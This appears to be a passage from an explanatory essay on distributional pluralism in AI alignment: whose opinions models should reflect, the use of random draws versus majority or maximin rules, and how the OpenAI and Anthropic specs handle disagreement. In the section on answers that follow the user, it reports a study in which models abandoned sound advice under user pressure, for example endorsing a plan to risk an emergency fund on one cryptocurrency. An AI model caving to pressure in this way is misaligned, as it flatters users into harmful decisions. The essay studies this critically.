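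Similarly, two models can both match the overall opinion of users in X and Y but differ in how well they match local opinion. One favors the policy in 67.5 percent of its answers to everyone. The other favors it in 30 percent of its answers in X and 80 percent in Y, which matches opinion in each place. The first model would have to change 37.5 percent of its answers in X and 12.5 percent in Y to do the same.

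Local targets solve this problem if the developer knows where users live and wants them to read what other people in their country think. Developers could also set targets by age, sex and religion, but they would soon run out of data. A survey of 1,000 people divided into 50 groups has about 20 people in each, so the estimated share of a group that holds a given view can have a standard error of 11 percentage points. Wu and Bodhwani warn that fine divisions can create differences between groups that the evidence doesn't support.

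### The case for each population

Developers have directly recorded only the raters' preferences about the model's answers, so any claim about what other people would have chosen is an estimate. Developers can also ask the raters whether the trained model suits them. But developers hire raters for their availability, cost and language skills, none of which gives someone a special right to shape what millions of others read.

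Ziems and colleagues point out that the people whose online writing is in the pretraining data also do part of the work of making a model, mostly without knowing it. Nobody asked them either, although their writing affects the reference model.

Users read the answers and act on them, but Ziems and colleagues note that most have little control over how developers design the models. Users can, however, switch to a competitor. In the October 2025 version of its Model Spec, the public description of how its models should behave, OpenAI (2025) justified giving wide latitude to the companies that build on its models by saying it expected those that restrict users too much to be less competitive.

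Who uses a chatbot depends on price, language and internet access, and also on the chatbot's answers. Suppose half of the users in X leave because the chatbot so often argues for a policy they oppose. Y's share of users then rises from 75 to 86 percent, and the target rises from 67.5 to 73 percent in favor. A developer who kept updating the target would move the model further from the views of the people who had left.

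A census describes a jurisdiction's citizens, who also have institutions for settling disagreements. In a democracy, they can vote out a government that regulates chatbots badly. They also live under whatever minimum wage their country adopts, so they have a stronger claim than foreigners to influence a model's answer about it. The case for using citizens' preferences is weaker where they can't choose their government. Wu and Bodhwani add that a model can reproduce a country's dominant norm without reflecting substantial disagreement within it, and that religious and linguistic communities often cross borders.

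Counting all people equally means that nobody's influence depends on their nationality or on whether they can afford a subscription. It seems especially appropriate for questions such as how to share the costs of climate change, where no smaller group has an obvious claim to decide. It seems much less appropriate for Wu and Bodhwani's example of whether a city should expand its car-free streets, because few people would want the rest of the world to outvote the residents. Worldwide survey data are also missing for most questions people ask a chatbot.

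An answer can affect people who never use the chatbot. Ziems and colleagues give the example of a model that helps doctors write clinical notes, which matter to patients, families, insurers and hospital administrators. Bao, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment Breaks at the Edge*, define a group as a legitimate stakeholder if a system's decision materially affects its welfare, rights, institutional role, domain authority or accountability obligations.

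The people affected by an answer are in principle the most attractive of the five candidates because they bear its consequences, but their preferences are also the hardest to use. Ziems and colleagues say that no formula determines which indirect stakeholders to prioritize, though they suggest asking who is missing from design decisions and who is most likely to suffer harm. The people affected also change with the prompt. In one case from Bao and colleagues, a hospital employee asks for a quick briefing for the board about a contractor's suspected data leak. The patients, compliance officers, board and contractor all have different interests in the answer, and no survey covers that combination of people.

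### Why a vote cannot settle who votes

Choosing among these populations by vote raises a difficulty that political theorists call the boundary problem. Whelan explains in *Democratic Theory and the Boundary Problem* (1983) that a vote on who belongs to the people requires a list of voters, so someone must already have decided who belongs. A further vote on that list would need its own list of voters.

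The outcome for the two countries depends on that prior decision. In a joint referendum, voters in X could use their nine-to-one majority to require that every person count equally. If each government had one vote, Y could block that rule.

Goodin's *Enfranchising All Affected Interests, and Its Alternatives* (2007) argues that everyone whose interests a decision affects should have a say in it. But who is affected depends on what the voters decide, and that depends on who votes. Goodin concludes that the electorate must include everyone whom any possible decision might affect, which for many decisions means nearly everyone in the world. Since a worldwide electorate is impractical, he regards limits on what a state may do to outsiders as second best. A chatbot developer could similarly match the opinions of users or citizens while forbidding answers that seriously harm anyone else.

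Miller objects in *Democracy's Domain* (2009) that democracy works best in a stable group whose members trust one another, which isn't possible if the membership changes with every decision. This objection has less force for a chatbot, because a reference population doesn't have to deliberate or keep a government in office. A developer could use one population for a question about city streets and another for a question about the climate. Other theorists would include only the people whom a decision legally binds. A chatbot's answer binds nobody, so their principle doesn't identify a reference population.

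In *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (2020), Gabriel asks which principles people could accept as fair while continuing to disagree, rather than whose values are correct. He considers several ways to find such principles, including looking for ones that different moral traditions already share, such as basic human rights. These would rule out some answers, but a developer couldn't use them to decide whether the target for X and Y should be 35, 55 or 67.5 percent.

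Developers could also ask what people would choose behind a "veil of ignorance," philosopher John Rawls's thought experiment in which people choose rules without knowing their place in society. Someone with an equal chance of being any of the 100 million people would have a 90 percent chance of living in X, which might favor counting every person equally. A more cautious chooser might prefer local targets out of concern about living in Y, where counting everyone equally would mean that only 35 percent of answers support the view that 80 percent of people hold. Gabriel's remaining approach, combining people's actual views through voting or something similar, raises Whelan's problem again because it requires a list of participants.

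In *A Matter of Principle?* (2025), Gabriel and Keeling argue that developers should align models with principles that come out of fair processes, and that developers owe a justification to the people a system affects. Affected people who have no vote would still be entitled to an explanation. But people who agree on principles can disagree about how to apply them, so someone would still have a good deal to decide.

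Buyl, Khalaf and colleagues (2025), in *AI Alignment at Your Discretion*, illustrate this with a user who feels tired and can't concentrate. A good answer should be accurate, refer the user to an expert, and avoid causing anxiety. These principles favor different answers. A rater who puts accuracy first may choose an answer that lists alarming diagnoses, while one who puts reassurance first may reject it. Buyl and colleagues compare raters to judges, who also have to weigh conflicting principles. Judges usually give reasons that other courts can review, whereas raters might only mark which answer is better. If a fair process chose the principles but left their ranking to raters, the raters would still decide many of the answers.

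### Whether preferences are the right material

Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, object to using preferences as the target, whoever holds them. They argue that people form preferences from their values, and that a ranking of options leaves out much of what those values mean. In Buyl and colleagues' example of this, two raters can choose the same medical answer, one because it is accurate and the other because it is calm, and the dataset will record identical preferences.

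Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also doubt that people can always compare their values on one scale. Someone choosing between a career in music and one in medicine may find neither better. If the two were equal, a slightly higher salary in medicine would make it the better choice, but often it doesn't. A reward model has to give each option a number, so it can't distinguish options that are equally good from options that a person can't compare.

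They propose instead aligning an AI system with norms that suit its role, which the people with a stake in that role would have to negotiate and accept. This challenges distributional pluralism more directly than any dispute over whom to count. A librarian asked about tax policy has professional norms to follow, and these don't include picking a proposal at random, weighted by popularity. If a chatbot has a similar role, matching the right population's opinions exactly would still be the wrong goal.

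Defenders of preferences as the target can reply that choices can be evidence about values without capturing everything about them. Developers could collect reasons along with choices, and ask again after people have had time and information. Norms for a chatbot's role also need someone's approval, and asking people whether they accept a norm is a way of asking what they prefer.

Defenders can add that preferences limit how far a developer can override people for their own good. OpenAI takes a similar position in the October 2026 Model Spec, warning that a model that "privately decides what someone 'really' wants" risks paternalism (quoted in Mowshowitz 2026, *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*). The model may point out that a user could regret sending an angry email, but it should not treat its prediction of what the user would eventually decide as a decision the user has already made. OpenAI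 gives the same warning about deciding what a future society should choose.

This reply works fairly well against the objection that preferences are hasty or uninformed, because reflection can improve them, but less well against the objection that preferences leave out people's reasons. A model could support the policy in exactly 35 percent of its answers and still defend it with arguments that none of the policy's supporters would use. To avoid this, developers would have to collect people's reasons as well as their positions, which few of the surveys and comparison datasets do.

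An opinion about a policy also differs from a preference about which answer to read. In the YouGov study by Zhang and colleagues, people in every country tended to choose the balanced chatbot answers. Suppose 35 percent of people favor a policy and 65 percent oppose it, but 60 percent on each side want to read a balanced account and the rest want to read their own side. A model that gives one-sided answers in a 35 to 65 ratio matches the split in opinion, but only about 22 percent of readers get the answer they would have chosen. If the model always gives the balanced account, 60 percent do. Developers therefore have to decide, before they collect data, whether to ask people what they think of a policy or which answer they want to read.

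### Sampling within a window of reasonable answers

Some of the opinions in any population are false or harmful. Sorensen and colleagues suggest that a model with distributional pluralism could avoid the harmful ones by sampling only within a window of reasonable answers, an idea they take from Overton pluralism. If p(y) is the share of the population that gives answer y, the model would give each answer in the window the probability

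π(y) = p(y) / Σ p(y′)

where the sum covers the answers in the window. Every other answer would have a probability of zero.

Questions with a correct answer need no sampling. Sorensen and colleagues count an answer as correct if someone can conclusively verify it or if the overwhelming majority of people from different backgrounds would agree with it. These tests can conflict when nearly everyone shares a misconception, so verification should take priority. On a mixed question such as the minimum wage, a model could give every user the same account of the evidence about jobs and vary only its recommendation with public opinion.

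Sorensen and colleagues suggest finding the window by surveying people, grouping answers that mean the same thing, and asking people which groups are reasonable. Developers could keep the answers with enough support, or remove some under their own rule, such as a safety policy. They could also list unreasonable answers and use another model to detect responses that imply one.

The choice of test matters a great deal for minorities. Suppose a population gives four answers to a question, and the third is harmful. The table compares a test that keeps only answers that at least 10 percent of people hold with one that removes only the harmful answer.

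| Answer | Share who hold it | After the 10 percent rule | After removing the harmful answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50% | 54% | 57% |
| B | 30% | 33% | 34% |
| C, harmful | 12% | 13% | 0% |
| D, harmless | 8% | 0% | 9% |

The 10 percent rule removes a harmless minority view and makes the harmful one slightly more common. It measures only how rare a view is, a weakness it shares with pruning unusual reward models from an ensemble.

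Asking whether an answer is reasonable works better, since people can consider a view reasonable without holding it. If 70 percent of people considered D reasonable and 20 percent said the same of C, a 50 percent threshold would keep D and remove C. But this test gives the majority a veto. If most people disliked a small religious group, they could exclude its harmless views by calling them unreasonable. To protect the group, someone would have to write a rule that public opinion can't override.

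A majority can also hold a harmful view. If 60 percent of a population held one and developers removed it from a model's answers, a view with 20 percent support would make up half of those that remained. Removing it may well be right, but the model would no longer give each answer as often as the population does, and the justification would have to come from a moral judgment about harm.

The window also depends on whom we count. Suppose 30 percent of people in country Y hold a view that nobody in country X holds. The view has 3 percent support if every person counts equally, 15 percent if every country does, and 22.5 percent if only the chatbot's users count. The 10 percent rule would exclude it in the first case and admit it in the other two.

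Experts, the public or developers could set the window of reasonable answers, but each option has limitations. Experts are well placed to judge evidence, but Sorensen and colleagues note that relying on expert annotators would be difficult to scale. It's also unclear who counts as an expert on questions such as how much inequality is acceptable. A poll can measure what the public finds reasonable, but it risks letting the majority veto minority views. Developers can apply one standard quickly across every topic, but their own interests could lead them to exclude reasonable answers that embarrass them. In the 2025 Model Spec, for example, OpenAI listed protecting itself from legal and reputational harm among its aims.

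Dividing the work would be more defensible. Experts would judge factual claims, a published list of rights would protect unpopular groups, and polls would help with the remaining questions. Developers would still have to decide which category each question belongs in. Bao and colleagues warn that a few dominant actors already have disproportionate influence over which preferences training optimizes, because large-scale training requires concentrated computing power, data and institutional authority.

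### The rules developers use now

OpenAI and Anthropic publish rules for how their models should handle disagreement, but neither company's rules aim for distributional pluralism. On October 29, 2026, OpenAI reorganized its Model Spec around five values, beginning with faithfulness to human intent. OpenAI explains in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* that models need to understand human intentions and values so that they can use good judgment in situations their instructions don't cover.

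According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), OpenAI writes the Model Spec and sets the boundaries, developers direct their applications within those boundaries, and users direct the model's work within the limits set by OpenAI and developers. Constantin's *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* (2026) reports that most of the rules are defaults that developers and users can change, with firm limits only where people need protection.

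On contested questions, the model should be objective by default. According to Newsroom America, a user or developer who wants a one-sided argument has to request it, and the model should not assume they want one because it would please them. So a user in country Y who asks about the policy shouldn't get an argument for it merely because most people in Y would like one.

A model that picked a side at random, in proportion to public opinion, would probably also break the objective default, since the user hasn't asked for a side. OpenAI's rules therefore explicitly support steerable pluralism, and their objective default is closer to Overton pluralism than to distributional pluralism. Users can still ask for figures on how opinion divides.

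One of OpenAI's principles from 2025, which Mowshowitz reports is unchanged, is that humanity should control how AI behavior is shaped. The order of authority, however, includes only OpenAI, developers and users. Everyone else benefits mainly from the prohibitions on harm and from the value that OpenAI calls care, which involves attending to the circumstances of those affected and following relevant social and professional norms. This resembles Goodin's fallback, in which outsiders have some protection but no vote. Following professional norms also brings the Spec closer to what Zhi-Xuan and colleagues recommend.

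Anthropic calls its rules for the Claude models a constitution. Mowshowitz contrasts its emphasis on character and virtue with OpenAI's principles and rules of action. In the January 2026 version, Anthropic compares Claude's position to that of a judge, mediator or civil servant who serves people across deep political and moral divides. By default, Claude should give balanced information on contested questions and not volunteer its own opinions on the most divisive ones. It should also be able to argue for a position in terms the people who hold it would recognize.

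Anthropic limits this reticence to questions on which reasonable, informed people disagree because their values differ or the evidence is ambiguous. Where the evidence is clear, Claude should say so plainly, even if some people won't like it. The result is a window of reasonable answers that Anthropic defines in general terms and Claude applies case by case, without a survey or a numerical threshold. The advantage is that a view can qualify however few people hold it. But outsiders will find it hard to check whether Claude applies the same standard to views that were rare in its training data as to views that were common.

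Both companies have also asked the public for input. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes the aim of AI that more people can "access, understand, and help shape." In an exercise published in August 2025, OpenAI had each participant rank the model's responses to between 5 and 20 prompts, on subjects where the ideal behavior might be a matter of opinion, and explain the rankings. The researchers compared these rankings with those a model produced by applying the existing Spec, and focused on the largest differences. In one of the two methods they tested, a reasoning model examined the disagreements as part of an automated process for proposing changes to the Spec.

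Collecting explanations partly answers the objection that a choice alone hides people's reasons. But the output was a set of proposed rules, and a rule applies to every user. If participants split 60 to 40 on a response, a rule can follow the majority's preference, set a compromise or leave the choice to each user, but it doesn't usually make the model follow the minority's preference in two answers out of five. OpenAI has since asked the public where they disagree with the balance in the 2026 Spec, as Constantin reports. An open invitation like this attracts volunteers, whose views may differ from other people's. Sortition-weighted training tries to correct this problem.

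In 2023, Anthropic and a nonprofit, the Collective Intelligence Project, ran Collective Constitutional AI, the public vote that produced the principles used in Sana and colleagues' test. The organizers kept proposals that had broad support across groups with different opinions. They left out divisive ones, including one that put the common good ahead of individual rights and another that put individual liberty ahead of collective welfare. Wu and Bodhwani caution that a collective constitution can be valuable without preserving the full distribution of disagreement. Leaving out both proposals is a reasonable way to write rules that most people can accept, but a model with distributional pluralism would have to express each view in proportion to the share of the public that holds it.

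## Whether a random draw treats minorities fairly

Suppose developers agree on a reference population and train a model that gives each answer exactly as often as members of that population rank it first. The model then acts as a random dictatorship, as if each user got the favorite answer of a randomly chosen member. It has perfect distributional pluralism, but that alone doesn't make it fair to people in the minority or to its users.

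### The case for drawing one ballot

Gibbard (1977), in *Manipulation of Schemes that Mix Voting with Chance*, describes the rule as drawing one ballot from a hat and letting its first choice win. Nobody can gain by lying, because a ballot that stays in the hat has no effect and the one that is drawn gives its voter whatever they put first. Kim and colleagues add that even if a whole group lies, it can't raise its favorite's chance of winning above the group's share of the population, a protection that standard preference training doesn't offer.

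Other rules are also immune to lying. A committee could draw two of the options at random and hold a majority vote between them, but everyone might prefer a third option to both. Gibbard proved that with three or more options, any rule that is immune to lying and never picks an option that everyone ranks below another must choose one voter by lottery and adopt that voter's first choice. If every voter has the same chance of being chosen, this is the draw from the hat. Brandt, Lederer and Romen note in *Relaxed Notions of Condorcet-Consistency and Efficiency for Strategyproof Social Decision Schemes* that, as a further consequence, no rule that is immune to lying can always choose the majority winner.

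Gibbard called the draw "unattractive" and considered all such lotteries "grossly defective" ways for a community to decide.

Saunders (2010), in *Democracy, Political Equality, and Majority Rule*, defends the draw as fair. In one example, three quarters of a society always want the cheapest option, and one quarter would pay more for beauty and a clean environment. Over four decisions, majority rule gives the larger group its way every time. Tossing a coin would give the smaller group its way about twice, which seems too often for a quarter of the population. Drawing one ballot at random would give it its way in about one decision in four.

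The draw helps most where the same people would otherwise always lose. In another of Saunders's examples, five people vote one way and three the other on each of eight decisions. Under majority rule, the five get their way every time, for a total of 40 individual wins, and the three never do. If each group won in proportion to its size, each member of the larger group would win five times and each member of the smaller group three times, for a total of 34. A draw produces this split only on average, but the chance that the smaller group loses all eight times is about 2 percent.

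The philosopher Robert Paul Wolff objected that a draw doesn't give each citizen an equal chance of getting their way, because the larger side wins more often. Saunders (2006) replies that the larger side's advantage follows from treating people equally, since each person has the same chance of deciding the outcome and a group's chance is the sum of its members' chances.

Saunders accepts that this defense has limits. Where majorities shift from issue to issue, majority rule is probably better, because it satisfies more people and everyone wins sometimes. A random draw suits conflicts of interest in which one group can expect to lose every vote and none of the options is terrible.

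### What one reader gets

*Choosing Representatives by Lottery Voting* (Amar, 1984) proposed the draw for electing legislatures but opposed it for single offices. If 2 percent of voters choose eccentrics, an assembly of fifty will have about one eccentric member, who can't do much harm. The same rule would occasionally elect an eccentric governor, who could paralyze the state.

All of a chatbot's answers taken together resemble the assembly, but what one user reads resembles the governor. Across a million conversations on the same question, a view that 2 percent of people hold would appear about 20,000 times. But most people ask once, and a user would need 149 independent answers for a 95 percent chance of seeing that view at least once, because 0.98¹⁴⁹ is just under 0.05. A 10 percent view would take 29 answers and a 20 percent view 14.

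Amar also expects minority legislators to influence their colleagues in debate before the assembly decides on bills by majority vote. A chatbot answers each user separately, so nobody weighs the minority's case against the majority's unless a user happens to see both.

A random draw can also disappoint the minorities it is meant to help. Someone in a 20 percent minority still gets the other side's answer four times in five, though that is better than getting it every time.

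Amar rejects the draw for votes on individual bills because the losers could submit the same bill the next day and get the opposite result. Chatbot users can likewise repeat a question until the answer changes. With an 80 to 20 split, a user who wants the minority's answer needs five attempts on average. Persistent users can therefore get whichever answer they like, while those who trust the first one may not realize that it was picked at random.

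The case for a draw is also weaker for chatbots than for voting. A town can adopt only one policy, so some people have to lose, and a lottery shares out the losses. A chatbot can give different answers to different users, or several views to the same user, so a draw has to be compared with these options as well as with majority rule.

### A compromise that nobody ranks first

Suppose half of a population wants answer A and half wants answer B. Each person gets a benefit of 1 from the answer they want and 0 from the other. A third answer, C, is a compromise worth 0.7 to everyone. A random draw over first choices gives each person an expected benefit of 0.5. C would give everyone more than that, but the draw never selects it because nobody ranks it first.

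Gibbard uses a case like this to prove a second theorem. With three or more options, any rule that never gives voters a reason to lie and never leaves everyone worse off than they could be must always follow the same person. Developers therefore can't fix the draw without either giving some voters a reason to lie or treating voters unequally.

When groups differ in size, the larger one needs a better compromise to prefer it to a random draw. If people value their own side's answer at 1 and the other side's at 0, a draw weighted by group size gives each person an expected benefit equal to their own side's share. In an 80 to 20 split, everyone prefers the compromise only if the majority values it above 0.8 and the minority values it above 0.2. The minority would accept a fairly poor compromise, but the majority would accept only one nearly as good as its favorite.

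A compromise can also be worse than either side's proposal. Saunders gives the example of a public project that some people want to fund fully and others not at all, where a small budget wouldn't be enough to complete it. If C were worth only 0.3 to everyone, the draw would be better. A developer who collects only first choices can't tell the two cases apart, because first choices don't show how much people value C.

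People here split evenly on every pair of answers, so sampling in proportion to exp(r) would again give each answer a third of the time. If C is worth 0.7, everyone's expected benefit is about 0.57, more than they would get from a draw exactly proportional to first choices. A draw that matches people's first choices less closely can therefore leave everyone better off.

### Majority choice, Nash learning and maximin

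Now suppose that 80 percent of users want answer A, 20 percent want answer B, and people value only their own side's answer. The table compares four rules, assuming that the users hold the same views as the reference population. The last column shows how many people read the answer they disagree with.

| Rule | Answers giving B | Majority gets its answer | Minority gets its answer | Average satisfaction | Readers who see the other side |
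|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority choice | 0% | 100% | 0% | 0.80 | 20% |
| Proportional draw | 20% | 80% | 20% | 0.68 | 32% |
| Maximin | 50% | 50% | 50% | 0.50 | 50% |
| Each user's own side | 20% | 100% | 100% | 1.00 | 0% |

With an 80 percent majority, the draw gives an average satisfaction of 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68. For a majority share of m, the draw lowers average satisfaction by (2m − 1)(1 − m) compared with majority choice. The loss is greatest, at 0.125, when the majority is 75 percent, as in Saunders's first example.

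Even when the average counts how strongly people feel, a random draw never produces a higher average than always giving the better of the two answers. If the minority gained more than four times as much from its answer, B, as the majority did from A, always giving B would produce the highest average. If the minority gained less than that, always giving A would. The case for the draw therefore has to rest on how it shares satisfaction between people.

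Nash learning from human feedback, a newer alternative to fitting a reward model, treats training as a game between two policies. Each policy produces an answer, and the one whose answer people prefer wins. Training looks for a policy that no other policy can beat more than half the time. Kim and colleagues explain that this amounts to a voting rule called maximal lotteries.

The method's developers designed it for circular preferences. When one answer beats every other answer in a majority vote, however, the method always gives that answer, so in the 80 to 20 case it gives the same results as majority choice.

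Even when the method does randomize, the probabilities needn't match the sizes of the groups. Suppose 45 percent of people rank three answers A, B, C, 30 percent rank them B, C, A, and 25 percent rank them C, A, B. Different majorities prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A. The maximal lottery gives A 50 percent of the time, B 10 percent and C 40 percent, so B, the favorite of 30 percent, appears much less often than C, the favorite of 25 percent. Kim and colleagues also note that an answer can become less likely under this rule after people rank it higher.

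Maximin starts from the worst-off group. Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *MaxMin-RLHF*, apply it to language models by training the policy to maximize

lowest average reward of any group − β × KL(policy, reference model)

They justify this with what they call an impossibility result. It compares the reward a group would get from a model trained only on its own preferences with what it gets from a model trained on everyone's. Under their assumptions, the gap is at least

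constant × ε × (1 − η) / β²

where η is the group's share of the population and ε measures how distinctive its preferences are. With everything else equal, this minimum gap is four times as large for a 20 percent group as for an 80 percent group. The theorem shows that one reward model can't fully suit groups with different preferences. It doesn't show that their proposed remedy is the fairest one.

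The method first sorts raters into groups without using demographic labels. It assigns each rater to whichever of several reward models best predicts their choices, refits the models, and repeats. It then trains the policy to increase the reward of whichever group is currently doing worst. Developers need to know which choices came from the same person, and they must decide how many groups to look for.

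In a small test with GPT-2, 80 percent of simulated raters preferred positive film reviews and 20 percent preferred short ones. Standard training produced positive reviews that were too long for the minority, while maximin training produced reviews that were both positive and short. This is a good result, but these two preferences are compatible, whereas a single answer can't both support and oppose a tax cut.

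The larger test used Tulu2-7B, with GPT-4 simulating the raters. When the two groups were the same size, a single reward model predicted the second group's choices correctly 70.4 percent of the time. When the first group outnumbered the second 10 to 1, that accuracy fell to 42 percent, which is worse than guessing. The next table shows how often GPT-4, judging by each group's preferences, favored the trained model's answers over the original model's, averaged over three pairs of groups.

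| Training | Larger group | Smaller group |
|---|---|---|
| Single reward, groups 10 to 1 | 55.0% | 45.4% |
| Single reward, equal groups | 55.2% | 52.9% |
| Maximin | 56.6% | 57.2% |

The maximin model did better for both groups. However, its reward models seem to have learned from equal numbers of raters in each group, so the equal-groups row is the fairer comparison. In that row, the smaller group gains about 4 points instead of 12. Each pair of groups also had only 50 test prompts, so differences of a few points could easily be due to chance.

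In the earlier example, maximin would choose the 0.7 compromise, which the draw can't choose. Maximin works less well when no compromise exists, because it ignores the size of each group. A group of 1 percent would get half of the answers, just as a group of 20 percent does, and ten groups with incompatible wishes would get a tenth each. Saunders's objection to tossing a coin applies here too, because maximin gives each member of a small group far more influence than each member of a large one. It would also give an extremist group an equal share of the answers unless someone had already excluded its view.

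### Several views in one answer

If every answer presents both sides, the reader doesn't need 149 attempts to find a 2 percent view. Sorensen and colleagues recommend this approach for advice in particular, citing studies in which opinionated or inconsistent advice from language models affected users' own judgments. A random draw would leave the direction of that influence to chance.

How an answer with both views compares with a random draw depends on how much readers value it. If everyone values it at 0.7, it slightly beats the draw's average of 0.68 in the 80 to 20 case. The minority's expected benefit rises from 0.2 to 0.7, while the majority's falls from 0.8 to 0.7. In the YouGov study, people in five countries tended to choose balanced answers, which suggests that many readers value such answers highly.

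Researchers have begun testing how well models do this. *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (2026) describes a benchmark of 60 questions, 45 of them from PRISM. The benchmark groups people by opinion, and a judge model predicts, on a scale from 1 to 5, how well represented each person would feel by an answer. An answer covers a group if the group's average score for it reaches a threshold, and the final score is the share of groups covered.

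On the inequality question, an answer that satisfied only supporters of the minimum wage would score 25 percent, as would one that satisfied only supporters of lower taxes. So a model that gave one proposal per answer would score low even if it matched the survey perfectly. The score weights each group equally, so an answer scores higher for addressing small groups, whether or not it indicates how small they are.

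The judge's instructions also affect the result. Under the original instructions, the judge estimated whether the whole answer would represent one person's view, which puts answers with several perspectives at a disadvantage. The researchers wrote a different prompt for such answers because some of their models produce them. Both prompts measure something useful, since a reader can find their view in a list and still feel that the answer as a whole doesn't represent them.

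*Where Models Converge and Humans Diverge* (2026) describes two other tests. PluralEval extracts individual opinions from real online discussions, groups similar ones, and checks which groups a model's answer expresses. The other test, based on book reviews, compares a model's output with an equal number of reviews by people, which helps because a small sample of people can also miss rare views.

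Wu and Bodhwani caution that broad coverage isn't enough if the views on the list lack real support. The result depends on who proposed the views and who judged them defensible. They recommend checking automated judges against human judgments, especially on perspectives the judge model may handle poorly.

The main danger of this approach is false balance. An answer that gives equal space to a view held by 98 percent of people and one held by 2 percent may lead readers to think that opinion or evidence is evenly divided. Stating how much support each view has would help, although Sorensen and colleagues observed in 2024 that models had difficulty expressing such figures.

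### Answers that follow the user

Giving each user their own side's answer scores a perfect 1.00 in the comparison of rules, because the comparison assumes that people want only that. The model's answers also split 80 to 20 across all users, matching the population, but no user reads a view they don't already hold.

In *From Sycophantic Consensus to Pluralistic Repair*, Vishwarupe, Shadbolt and Jirotka (2026) argue that researchers have overlooked this difference. Tests of pluralism usually assess a model's answers in aggregate, but each user sees only the responses to what they have said. A model that agrees with everyone can therefore look diverse overall while hiding disagreement from each user. They propose judging whether a model acknowledges the limits of a view, points out conflicts between values, and changes its position for good reasons rather than under pressure.

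The test uses two-step conversations in which a user makes a claim and then insists on it without new evidence. In an illustrative example, a user plans to put an entire emergency fund into one cryptocurrency. The model first advises caution but endorses the plan after the user says the model is being too careful.

| | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Conversations | 198 | 100 |
| Model moved toward the user's view | 73.2% | 81.4% |
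| Changes of position based on reasons | 18.4% | 11.2% |
| Changes that gave in to pressure | 49.1% | 62.3% |

In 24.7 percent of its first answers and 11.6 percent of its second answers, Claude acknowledged that a view was only one of several. Both models held firm more often on factual claims than on personal or professional matters, where minority values may need the most protection.

These figures probably overstate the problem. A third of the users' claims were broadly correct, so moving toward them wasn't always a mistake. The coders also counted ambiguous changes as giving in, which raises that figure, although the paper calls it a lower bound. Both models are now old. Vishwarupe and colleagues call the study illustrative and acknowledge that people from different traditions may disagree about what makes a good reason.

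The argument also applies to the random draw. In the 80 to 20 case, 32 percent of readers would see the opposing side's answer, so the draw doesn't create an echo chamber. But each answer presents only one side, and a reader who gets their own side's view sees no sign that anyone disagrees.

Steerable pluralism requires a model to argue for a view on request, which is different from agreeing with a user unprompted. A user who asks for the best case for lower taxes knows that other cases exist. The risk is greater when a model guesses the user's opinion. If 60 percent of a religious group holds a view and the model gives that view to every member, it misrepresents the other 40 percent, who are a minority within the minority. Sorensen and colleagues warn that broadly defined groups can lead to this kind of stereotyping. The current defaults at OpenAI and Anthropic, which call for balance unless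 a user asks for one side, should reduce both unprompted agreement and stereotyping.

### Uses that suit a random draw

Simulating a population is the clearest use for a random draw. If 20 percent of a population holds a view, a researcher testing a questionnaire on 1,000 simulated people needs about 200 of them to hold it. Always choosing the majority view would produce none, and most respondents don't answer a survey with a balanced summary of both sides. A draw would usually produce between 175 and 225. To keep the combinations of opinions realistic, the researcher should draw each simulated person's opinions together as a set.

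Sampling is most useful when the simulated people have to write in their own words or interact with one another. For multiple-choice questions, the model's probabilities are enough.

A draw can also make sense when many users' choices add up to one result. Suppose a million people ask a chatbot to pick one of two good charities, and all of them donate to the one it names. If the public favors one charity 80 to 20, the other gets nothing under majority choice but about a fifth of the donors under a draw. This is close to Amar's assembly, because the total is what matters and no single user is much worse off with either answer. Saunders suggests that a draw also suits friends choosing a restaurant, where the stakes are low and people trust one another.

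Sorensen and colleagues advise against randomness where developers need tight control over a model's behavior. If two people in identical circumstances ask whether they qualify for a welfare benefit, they should get the same answer, regardless of how the public would divide on the question.
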